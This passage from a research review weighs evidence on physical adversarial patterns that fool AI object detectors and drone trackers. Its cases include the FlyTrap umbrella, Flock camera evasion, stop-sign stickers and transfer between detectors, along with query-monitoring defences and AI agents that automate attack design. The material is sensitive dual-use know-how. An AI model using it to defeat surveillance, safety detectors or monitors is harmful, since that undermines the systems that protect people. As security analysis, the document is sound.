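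A net gun has a range of nine metres, and the team used one to capture a Mini 4 Pro. At half a metre, a drone is close enough to hit with the umbrella. All of these successes came from the umbrella with the human-shaped pattern. The other patterns, computed against older trackers, failed on every product. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the person doesn't by itself explain the result. But with only ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

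The team reported the weakness to both manufacturers. In UC Irvine's announcement, Xie spoke of "urgent needs for security improvements" before such drones spread to critical infrastructure.

### How far this bears on hiding

FlyTrap used a pattern computed on a public model, printed by an online umbrella service and held by hand to change how three closed commercial drones behaved outdoors. The pattern is designed to raise the tracker's confidence rather than hide anyone, because the attack fails if the drone loses its target. But like a hiding attack, it is computed on a surrogate model, printed on an object and shown to a camera. FlyTrap is strong evidence that these steps can work in the real world, and it makes it hard to argue that keeping a model secret, or the losses in printing, will stop every physical attack.

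Hiding an object is also harder than the umbrella attack because a hiding patch has to push the score of every overlapping candidate box below the detection threshold, whereas the umbrella only has to produce one box that the tracker scores above the others. The umbrella also becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because the pattern looks larger and clearer to its camera.

Xie and colleagues think the pattern may have transferred because it resembles a person. A small human figure is a natural decoy for a tracker that follows people, but it wouldn't help someone hide from a person detector, which would draw a box around the figure. In digital tests, an umbrella showing an ordinary photograph of the target already scored 36%. The team didn't fly the commercial drones against such an umbrella, so their results don't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of a good decoy.

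In another experiment, which did involve an object detector, Xie and colleagues tried to evade a defence that raises an alarm when the tracker's output doesn't match a separate detector's or when the person's pose looks wrong. Even a pattern computed to fool all of these models set off the alarm 52% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary umbrella. They attribute this to the difficulty of controlling the detector consistently across frames and videos, which is also the main problem in hiding from one. FlyTrap is therefore good evidence that physical attacks can work on commercial products, but only modest evidence that hiding attacks can.

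Some work from 2026 comes closer to hiding objects. *ColorFD* (2026) describes patches of coloured paper, computed without access to a detector's internals, that stopped a YOLO model from detecting any of the test aircraft in a controlled imaging setup. Outside the laboratory, the security researcher Bill Swearingen makes patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms, according to Tsui's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports that roadside cameras made by Flock failed to recognize his wrapped Toyota as a car. A demonstration with one car doesn't establish a success rate, but it does show hiding from a system in everyday use.

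Attacks that do not hide objects are also growing in number. Black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In *Banshee* (2026), sound waves made a commercial drone switch to the wrong target in 60% of in-flight attempts.

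### Why attackers might do better than the averages

Published success rates usually average over good and bad conditions, but an attacker can often wait for good ones. With the most extreme of the December 2017 patterns, the detector found the sign in 37% of all frames but in only 17% of frames with trees behind the sign, so an attacker would pick a sign in front of trees. The person with the umbrella can keep it folded until the drone is near and then aim it. This works when the attacker can see the camera or knows where it is, but RAND's hypothetical attacker, who is hiding from aircraft, can't choose the conditions.

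It is also often true that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and failure costs nothing, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The Mini 4 Pro came within six metres in 30% of attempts, so five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Hiding, however, often requires every attempt to succeed. Someone who has to pass ten cameras without being recorded has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$), even with a 90% chance of evading each one, because the defender needs only one detection. A thief who can leave whenever an alarm sounds can try again later, but a fugitive has to evade every camera.

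Both calculations assume attempts are independent, but the drone flights suggest they are not. One umbrella worked on all three products and the others worked on none, so a person carrying one of the others would have gained nothing by trying again.

Practising in private helps an attacker find a pattern that works. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy the same model of drone and reverse-engineer it. Even without taking it apart, the attacker can test many patterns in a field. This weakens the objection from Cao and colleagues that probing a black-box system raises alarms, because an attacker who owns the product can test it without sending anyone suspicious queries. The argument doesn't extend to military systems that nobody can buy, or to services that run on the defender's own computers, where the defender can record every test. Manufacturers can also change the software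 after the attacker has finished practising.

Finally, attackers can build on published work. Xie and colleagues released their code, patterns, data and trained models, and their digital experiments run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Manufacturers can use the same release to test their products and to train models against the published patterns. But Cao and colleagues' tests of published patches showed that downloading a pattern is not enough to produce a working attack. Open code mostly saves an attacker the work of computing a pattern, and the 2017 stop signs had already shown that a near-perfect score on stored images guarantees little about how the printed pattern will perform.

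## The view that only tests of whole systems can tell

The first two camps argue mostly about how often a pattern fools a detector or tracker. A third group, many of them security engineers, thinks this rate is a poor guide to risk, whether it is high or low. The detector is one part of a larger system, and the attacker wants to defeat the purpose of that system.

### Component-level and system-level success

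Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) define the two kinds of test in their *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of review), which covers 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving software. A component-level test measures only the attacked model, for example by counting the frames in which a detector misses a stop sign. A system-level test runs the complete driving software, on a real car or in a simulator, and measures what the car does.

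The patch with the higher success rate per frame isn't always the one that makes a car run a stop sign. Suppose a car approaches the sign at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its detector processes 20 frames a second, or one per metre. The detector can normally find the sign from 100 metres away, and hard braking takes 25 metres. Patch A hides the sign in 90 of the 100 frames, but the detector finds it in the ten frames between 60 and 50 metres, so the car stops in time. Patch B hides the sign in only 80 frames, but these are all the frames from 100 metres down to 20, so the car brakes too late and runs the sign.

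Shen and colleagues note that a detection error may not matter if the object is still far away, or if the tracker keeps following the object despite the error. They cite an estimate that an attack on the camera detector alone can succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking. In their own simulations of stop-sign attacks, which covered 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

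Only 25.4% of the reviewed work included a system-level test, compared with 100% in security research on drones. For work on camera object detection, the share was 7.4%. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that all earlier attacks of this kind on driving were judged frame by frame. System-level tests are uncommon in driving research partly because a self-driving test car can cost $250,000 and needs somewhere safe to drive.

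System-level results are hard to generalize. A patch that causes a crash at motorway speed may not cause one on a local road, where the car needs much less distance to brake. Researchers can also rarely test the commercial systems that matter most, because the owners keep them closed.

### What real attackers do

The best-known criticism of research that attacks models in isolation is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by academics and staff of Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. Computing gradients means doing the backward calculation that researchers usually use to make a patch.

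Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the team examined by hand, the attackers had used old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

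This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The sample contained only pages that the model had classified with low confidence. A well-computed attack would make the model misclassify a page with high confidence, so that page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

The second case is Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers stop most attacks, including automated probing, and few messages reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to get past every layer and may never learn which one blocked the message. The comparison with cameras is imperfect, though, because anyone can walk past a camera without first getting through an account check or a spam filter.

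The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish. The third-placed team needed 608 but was the first to finish. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually count the queries an attack needs, which would make the slower team look more efficient. Apruzzese and colleagues screened 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

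They also found that researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In one paper, the black-box attacker has no data for building a surrogate model, while in another, the attacker already has trained models for the same task. That difference could determine whether someone trying to hide an object can compute a pattern at all.

### How much access attackers have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, in which an outsider has the model and can submit inputs to it. The share rose to 34.6% when the researchers also counted systems where outsiders can submit inputs but don't have the model. Almost half (48.1%) said outsiders couldn't query their model.

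Among respondents who allowed queries, most allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of respondents reported. But these attacks also work on systems that allow more than 1,000 queries, which about 24% of respondents reported. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, black-box attacks also work less well on real cloud services than published results suggest.

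Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, but that all six types of attack they studied remain possible in practice. Their survey questions suit online services better than cameras. The owner of a security camera might truthfully answer that outsiders can't query the model, even though every passer-by supplies it with images. The survey is therefore better evidence of how easily an attacker could develop a pattern than of how easily the attacker could show it to a camera.

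Kevin Eykholt, who led the 2018 work on stop-sign stickers, has since criticized the field's assumptions. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined a published attack that they consider typical, in which a doctor or nurse looks at a patient's records without permission and hides this from a program that searches the hospital's access logs for anomalies. The attacker has white-box access to the program, which Eykholt and colleagues find implausible for medical staff. In the version where the attacker knows only part of the logs, they still know about 24,700 entries a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. This comparison is rough, since one patient can generate many entries, but the gap is very large. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the program.

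They also reviewed four documented attacks on working systems. Researchers carried out three of them. The fourth was a tax fraud in China, in which criminals bypassed the phone's camera and fed computer-generated faces directly into a facial recognition app. Raff and colleagues make a related objection to academics' attacks on production systems without malice. These show that an attack is possible, but it is often unclear who else would want to carry it out.

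According to Eykholt and colleagues, researchers tend to skip reconnaissance, the stage at which the attacker learns about the target and is easiest to notice. The team ran two standard attacks against a small image classifier. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded, after an average of 7 to 72 queries. The team then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50. It detected the attacker in 59 to 93 of 100 trials, depending on the attack and the model. An attacker could evade the monitor by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this took longer, and the attacker had to guess fairly accurately how many queries the monitor kept.

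This kind of monitoring doesn't help against an attacker who has already made the pattern, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that the model itself then has to be robust. Many hiding attacks work this way, since a patch computed on a surrogate model needs no queries to the target.

Studying the whole system can also raise the estimate of risk. Smith and Ingram survey ways to attack an AI system through its model files, data, software and hardware. They report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An intruder who can alter a detector's parameters could make it miss chosen objects without printing an adversarial pattern. The survey gives examples but doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

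### Rating a traffic-sign attack

The car industry already has a procedure for comparing such threats. Under its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains, the standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility, but one of its suggested methods adds up points for five factors. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, list the points:

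| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. Up to 13 points count as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

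In another *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) applied this method to published attacks on car cameras, including a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues that used stickers against object detectors. The sticker attack scores 11 points for white-box knowledge, 6 for expertise, 4 for specialized equipment and none for access, which Kühr and colleagues judged by the distance at which the attack worked. They left time out of all their ratings. The attack's total is 21, so its feasibility is rated low.

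To get the risk value, they number the four levels of feasibility $F$ and of impact $I$ from 1 to 4 and calculate

$$R=\max\Big(1,\ \mathrm{round}\Big(5\cdot\frac{I\cdot F}{16}\Big)\Big)$$

Low feasibility is 2 and a major impact is 3, so the formula gives 1.9, which rounds to a risk of 2 out of 5. This result depends heavily on two of the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
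|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, time left out (as published) | 21 | low | 2 |
| White-box, a month's work | 25 | very low | 1 |
| Black-box, time left out | 10 | high | 4 |
| Black-box, a month's work | 14 | medium | 3 |
| Black-box, six months' work | 20 | low | 2 |

The knowledge score is the most questionable. Kühr and colleagues give every white-box attack 11 points, but in Abouelnaga and Jakobs' list the points depend on how secret the information is. If a car used a detector whose parameters were public, a white-box attack on it would score 0 for knowledge, and its risk would rise from 2 to 4 even though the stickers were the same.

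A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre offers some evidence on the time and expertise an attack requires. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) tried to reproduce a published white-box attack that uses patches to make a classifier misread traffic signs. In digital tests, their version succeeded 75% of the time under the original set of image distortions, close to the published 78%, but only 55% of the time under a different set. When they stuck printed patches to a real stop sign in a laboratory, small changes in camera angle could make the attack succeed or fail. They concluded that an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge. Some of their difficulties came from faulty code and missing documentation. Better software could fix those problems, but it wouldn't make the patch less sensitive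 to angle.

The method has no separate factor for reliability. The points measure the effort behind a successful attack, so a patch that works on one approach in five can get the same score as one that always works. The impact rating assumes that the detector's error affects the braking, which only a system-level test can establish. Where several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one. If the harm is a car driving through a junction, covering the sign with a bag scores almost no points, which makes it the more feasible attack, so the stickers add nothing to the risk value.

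### Where the three views part

RAND and its critics disagree mainly about how much an attacker must know, whether a pattern survives printing and filming, and whether the attacker can get it in front of the sensors. The security engineers disagree with many researchers in both camps about the effect on the system, because the engineers don't accept a high rate of missed frames as proof of danger or a low one as proof of safety. They largely agree with RAND about the attacker's alternatives and expect people to choose the cheapest method that works.

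## How much the attacker must know about the detector

RAND lists high knowledge requirements among the main reasons hiding attacks are hard to carry out. But the FlyTrap umbrella worked on three commercial drones whose software the researchers had never seen. These two facts are easier to reconcile if we separate the kinds of knowledge an attacker can have, because they differ a lot in how hard they are to get and how much they help.

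### What there is to know

The detector's parameters, also called weights, are the most useful thing for an attacker to have, and a white-box attack requires them. The attacker can download them if the owner uses a public model unchanged. Otherwise the attacker has to extract them from a product or steal them.

A network's architecture is the number and kind of its layers and how they connect. An attacker can often guess it roughly. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers tend to settle on the same few designs, so an enemy who learns that the Pentagon has an image-recognition system can be fairly sure it runs on a convolutional network. The finer design choices are harder to guess.

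Training data varies most in how hard it is for an attacker to obtain. Many detectors start from COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, but a military or industrial owner will usually add private images. An attacker who lacks those images has to collect and label substitutes.

Finally, an attacker who can see the target's output scores may not need a surrogate model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that improves a patch using only those scores and a limited number of queries. It worked against YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS. Few camera systems show outsiders their scores, though. When Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues attacked a production car's sign reader in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), they could see only its final output for each sign, and only while the car was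 moving.

### RAND's five attackers

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much some of this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and it classified 73% of the pictures correctly. They then simulated five attackers, who all used the same simple technique of changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The best-informed attacker computed these changes on the target itself, while the other four had to train a surrogate.

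| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and training data | 65 points | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| None of these | 55 points | 18% |

The target's accuracy under attack was 18% when the attacker knew nothing about it, ten percentage points higher than when the attacker had full knowledge. The difference hardly matters in practice, since random guessing would get 10% of the pictures right, and Zhang and colleagues accept that either level of accuracy would disrupt the defender's operations. They suspected that a quirk of the set-up explained the result, so they repeated the no-knowledge attack after heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor. The target's accuracy rose to 20%.

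The table also fits poorly with RAND's advice to protect parameters and training data first. An attacker who had everything else gained two points from the parameters. Training data added five points for an attacker who knew the architecture and two for one who didn't. Knowing the architecture added six points for an attacker who had the data and three for one who didn't. These gaps are small and come without margins of error, so their order may be due to chance, but they give no reason to protect the training data before the architecture.

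So RAND's headline claim that attackers need to know a lot about their target doesn't come from this experiment. The claim may still be right, because the experiment made things easy for an attacker who knew little. Zhang and colleagues suggest in a note that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the surrogate came out very similar to the target. The attacker also changed every pixel directly, with no printer or camera in between, and the target was a classifier, not a detector. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim as it applies to detectors.

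### Why detectors are harder to fool at second hand

The program that computes a patch exploits anything that lowers the surrogate's scores, including quirks that no other network shares, so the patch usually loses some of its effect on a new model.

That loss of effect hurts an attack on a detector more than an attack on a classifier. Suppose a patch lowers the best score for a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.1 on the surrogate, but only to 0.5 on the target. If the target's threshold is 0.25, it still reports the pedestrian. The target may also form its candidates differently, so a patch that suppresses all the surrogate's candidates can leave one of the target's untouched.

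Patches made for other tasks have very little effect on detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3.0 to 4.4 points. Faster R-CNN, for instance, fell from 36.9 to 33.6. Adding image noise to the patches lowered its score to 20.9, but the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the patches may have contributed little to that drop.

The surrogate's training data matters because it affects which features the network learns. A model trained on street photographs may rely on faces and legs, which a camera pointing straight down hardly records. A patch that suppresses those features would then have little effect on a detector trained on aerial images.

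Published transfer tests mostly avoid the problem of unknown training data. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacked eight detectors, all pretrained on COCO. Its "black-box" attacker therefore resembles RAND's attacker who has the training data but not the architecture. A detector trained on private images would probably be harder to fool than such tests suggest, but the tests don't measure how much harder.

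### How much a patch loses on an unseen detector

Huang and colleagues designed a clothing pattern meant to hide people from cameras mounted high above a street. They computed it using YOLOv2, an early detector, which then missed about 90% of the rendered pedestrians wearing it. The smallest versions of three later models in the same family missed fewer: 36% for YOLOv8, 33% for YOLOv10 and 8% for YOLOv12.

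Older patterns had become almost ineffective. Huang and colleagues tested seven published ones, also made for YOLOv2, against the three newer models, and with six of the seven the models still found at least 92% of the people. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven current models on photographs of people wearing adversarial shirts designed for older detectors. All eleven located the wearer in at least 95% of the pictures. Like the tests by Cao and colleagues, these results suggest that an attacker needs more than a downloaded patch.

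How well a pattern transfers between detector designs depends on the direction. Besides the YOLO family, Huang and colleagues tested Deformable DETR, a detector built on a *transformer*, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part. Patterns computed on YOLO models fooled it in 16% to 62% of cases, while patterns computed on it fooled YOLO models in about 74%. The choice of surrogate therefore matters, and an attacker who doesn't know the target might do better to compute the pattern on a transformer. For patterns going from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, the paper gives inconsistent figures: a range of 4% to 30% in one place, and a success rate of 79% for the pattern computed on YOLOv2 in another. I would not rely on either figure.

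Two papers from April 2026, both from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, aim specifically at better transfer. For driving, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, in the hope of catching weaknesses that the two share. The only detector they held back was SSD, another one-stage model. They also tried other combinations of sources, which makes it possible to compare each detector's mAP when it was a source and when it was not:

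| Patch on each object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 (unseen) |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 (unseen) | 21.0 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 (unseen) | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| Computed on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The main patch was computed without SSD, yet it lowered SSD's score by 20 points compared with the white patch. The best patch computed using SSD lowered it by 31. About two-thirds of the achievable effect carried over, much more than Huang and colleagues found for the newer YOLO models. Oddly, YOLOv5 scored lower with a patch computed without it (28.2) than with one computed using it (33.1), so some of these differences must come from which models are paired, or from chance.

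These numbers cover every kind of object, and Zhu and colleagues note that their patches produce false boxes in a driving simulator, so readers can't tell from the table how many objects vanished. They also photographed printed patches on vehicles and people, but they give only example pictures, not success rates.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) covered more detectors in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, but their results are harder to interpret. They computed patches on seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN and tried each patch on all eight. No detector kept more than 45% of its original score. But the labels on their results contradict the text about which detector each patch was made on and which it was tested on. If the labels are right, a patch made on YOLOv2 leaves YOLOv3 with 0.5% of its score, while YOLOv3's own patch leaves it with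 12%, which seems unlikely. If the text is right, almost any patch works against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN resists best, which is more plausible. In that case, Faster R-CNN keeps 28% of its score against its own patch and 32% to 44% against the others, while YOLOv9 keeps 7% against its own and 15% to 26% against the others.

Yan and colleagues include no plain patch for comparison, so an unknown part of the damage comes from covering people up. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) avoids this problem by testing every target model with a control the same size as the patch. In their physical test, Yan and colleagues filmed a printed patch, 24 centimetres square, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They don't break down the printed results by source and target.

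None of the three papers gives a success rate for a printed hiding pattern on a detector it was not made for. Huang and colleagues filmed people in printed garments, and one garment defeated YOLOv5 in 75% of the pictures in one set, but that garment had been computed on YOLOv5. Losses from transfer and printing probably compound, since a pattern that only just works on a new model would fail if printing weakened it further.

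### Transformers and detectors that take instructions

Some recent detectors have an open vocabulary, so the user types what to look for. Vision-language models answer a written request by writing out the coordinates of a box. Liang and colleagues attacked both kinds, along with conventional detectors, using full knowledge of each model to compute a separate patch for it. They counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square the size of the patch. All the tests were digital, so the results show roughly what a fully informed attacker could achieve before printing the patch.

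For a selection of their models, the table gives the share of pictures in which the model drew no boxes. The patches were computed on ordinary photographs, and the last column uses street scenes filmed from a car.

| Model | Type | No box, ordinary photographs | No box, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | conventional, convolutional | 73% | 82% |
| RT-DETRv2 | conventional, transformer | 54% | 61% |
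| YOLO-World | open vocabulary | 16% | 22% |
| Grounding DINO Base | open vocabulary | 30% | 1% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 0% | 0% |

Transformer-based and open-vocabulary detectors are not immune, although YOLO-World held up well. Qwen3-VL always drew a box because it writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it detects anyone. The patch could only move the box to the wrong place, which happened in 20% of the ordinary photographs and 40% of the street scenes. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one because the software that receives it has no sign that anything went wrong. But if a person is trying to stay unnoticed, a misplaced box may still bring a guard to look.

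Knowing the model is not much use to an attacker who can't predict the scene. These attackers knew every parameter of the model, but when the setting changed, objects almost stopped disappearing outright for Grounding DINO and InternVL3 (last column). Total failures fell less, from 55% to 40% for Grounding DINO and from 58% to 35% for InternVL3, because the models now put many of the boxes in the wrong place.

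The attacker may also need to know how the request to the model is worded. Under three paraphrases of the original request, InternVL3's failure rate fell from 58% to between 28% and 46%, while MiniCPM-V's rose from 9% to between 20% and 43%. The system's owner therefore can't rely on keeping the wording secret as a defense.

Less is known about transfer to these newer designs. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches from convolutional detectors on transformer models, but those models were classifiers rather than detectors, and the study left a comparison with random noise for later work.

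### Trial and error in place of knowledge

An attacker who can't learn about the target system can make many patterns and keep the ones that seem likely to work on other systems. Morgulis and colleagues, at the car-electronics company Harman, did this in 2019. They wanted to make a car misread speed limits, and expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on its unknown software. They computed about 1,500 signs using their own classifiers, displayed them on a television screen, photographed them from various distances and angles, and tested the pictures on a separate classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of views. The team printed some of these and drove past them on a test track.

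Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on nearly every lap. Presumably the screening helped because a pattern that beats two different models is more likely to rely on something that a third model shares. The work required a television and a lot of time, but no inside information. Morgulis and colleagues counted signs that the car ignored as failures. These would be successes for a hiding attack, so the 40% figure doesn't directly apply to such attacks. The figure also comes from a 2019 car, and in a later series of 30 tests on commercial systems, 28 failed.

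Trial and error works even better if the attacker can watch the real system respond and adjust a projected pattern immediately, but few attackers have that access.

### What secrecy and other defences cost

Secrecy seems to protect detectors more than RAND's experiment suggests. The drop from 90% to between 8% and 36% in Huang and colleagues' tests is far larger than RAND's ten points. But secrecy helps only if the hidden model differs from public ones. If an owner installs a standard detector without changing it, the only secret is which detector it is.

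RAND tested a fallback in case an attacker steals the model's parameters. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the rest as spares. After a theft, the defender switches to a spare, and the attacker has only a surrogate for the model now in use. But each model learns from less data. Against the ignorant attacker, a single model trained on all the data was right 18% of the time, while models trained on a third of it were right 10% to 12% of the time. If the single model's parameters were stolen, it would be right 8% of the time. Splitting the data therefore raises accuracy by two to four percentage points if there is a theft, but lowers it by six to eight if there isn't.

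Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker has stolen the parameters, and assume that the defender always notices. Taking 11% as the accuracy of the spares, the two policies break even when

$$8q+18(1-q)=11\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.7$$

Shelving models is therefore worthwhile only if theft is more likely than not. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only where a white-box attack is very likely. Training every spare on the full data wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker with the right architecture and data but not the parameters still brought the target down to 10%.

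Their other defence scrambles each image in a secret way, for example by shuffling its pixels, before it reaches the model. A model trained on scrambled images responds to patterns that the attacker can't reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But convolutional networks rely on local structure, which shuffling destroys, and the model's own accuracy fell by 20%, to 53% if they mean percentage points or 58% if they mean a relative drop. By the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, if attacks and ordinary errors are equally harmful, such a loss is worthwhile only when at least 20% to 27% of all inputs are attacks. A detector would probably lose more accuracy than a classifier, since it also has to locate objects.

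Training the detector on patches combines better with secrecy. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that patches computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN almost completely failed against a version trained on patches. Its trained detectors also resisted patches computed on other detectors better than patches computed with full knowledge of the detector under attack. This training takes a lot of computation, but it works best against poorly informed attackers, the kind owners are most likely to face.

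### Whether AI agents replace expertise

Knowing about the target helps an attacker only if they have the skill to turn that knowledge into a working pattern. Part of that skill is getting research code to run, and trouble with this hampered Hamon and Junklewitz when they tried to reproduce a traffic-sign attack. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) also struggled to run published code. They selected 211 papers that describe defences against adversarial examples and have public code, but could get the code from only 46 to work.

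They used these defences to test AI agents, programs built on language models that write and run code by themselves. Each agent received a paper and its code and had to produce images that beat the defence. The highest success rate was 75% on 24 versions simplified for teaching, but only 21% on 51 real implementations. Those figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) uses agents to design attacks that reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data. The paper acknowledges that such a system could help adversaries find stronger attacks, and that the approach extends to adversarial examples.

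None of this work involves an object detector or a printed pattern, so the effect on hiding attacks is an inference. The inference seems safe for the digital part of an attack, where a program can score every attempt automatically and an agent can try again thousands of times. Printing a pattern and filming it gives slower feedback.

Kühr and colleagues gave a white-box sticker attack 21 points under the car industry's points system. If an agent let a proficient person do the expert's work, the total would fall to 18 and the risk would rise from 2 to 3. The 11 points for secret knowledge of the model would remain, because an agent that can write the attack still needs to obtain the model's parameters.

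## Whether a printed pattern still works when seen from above

The main physical evidence for the view that the risk is small is RAND's desert trial, in which patches that worked on stored images failed once they were printed and filmed from a drone. That evidence is much weaker if a better patch would have worked.

### The Jeep and the drone

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the fuller account in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and pines, while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. They recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres) and all but one at a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. In some, the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. Glare, dust and trees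 made the Jeep harder to detect and distorted the patches.

All four target models were versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO's everyday photographs. The team trained the other three further on overhead images: xView (satellite pictures with 60 kinds of object), COWC (aerial pictures of cars), and RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert. None of these sets closely matched the test site, which the team considered typical of how people use such models.

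For each model they computed two square patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide. They printed patches up to four feet (1.2 metres) square on fabric and several kinds of paper. They fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran all four models on the footage, but were "unable to identify a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". In their example frames, the xView model still detected the Jeep, usually labelling it as some kind of truck, and drew no false boxes on the patch.

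The team then checked whether they had made a mistake. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the xView model drew many false boxes on them but none on a photograph of a white wall, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. The attack also worked when they pasted a patch digitally into the desert footage, so the scenery wasn't preventing it. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, the model drew no false boxes on the patches. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that differences in scale and lighting could be the cause.

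### Two accounts of one trial

All five authors of that paper also worked on the RAND report, yet the two publications describe the result differently:

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | four | three, all trained on overhead images |
| Effect at about 100 feet | none | the detector boxed the Jeep wrongly, as two objects |
| Effect higher up | none | none |
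| Likely cause of failure | the pattern is very sensitive to changes of scale | the camera can't make out the pattern |

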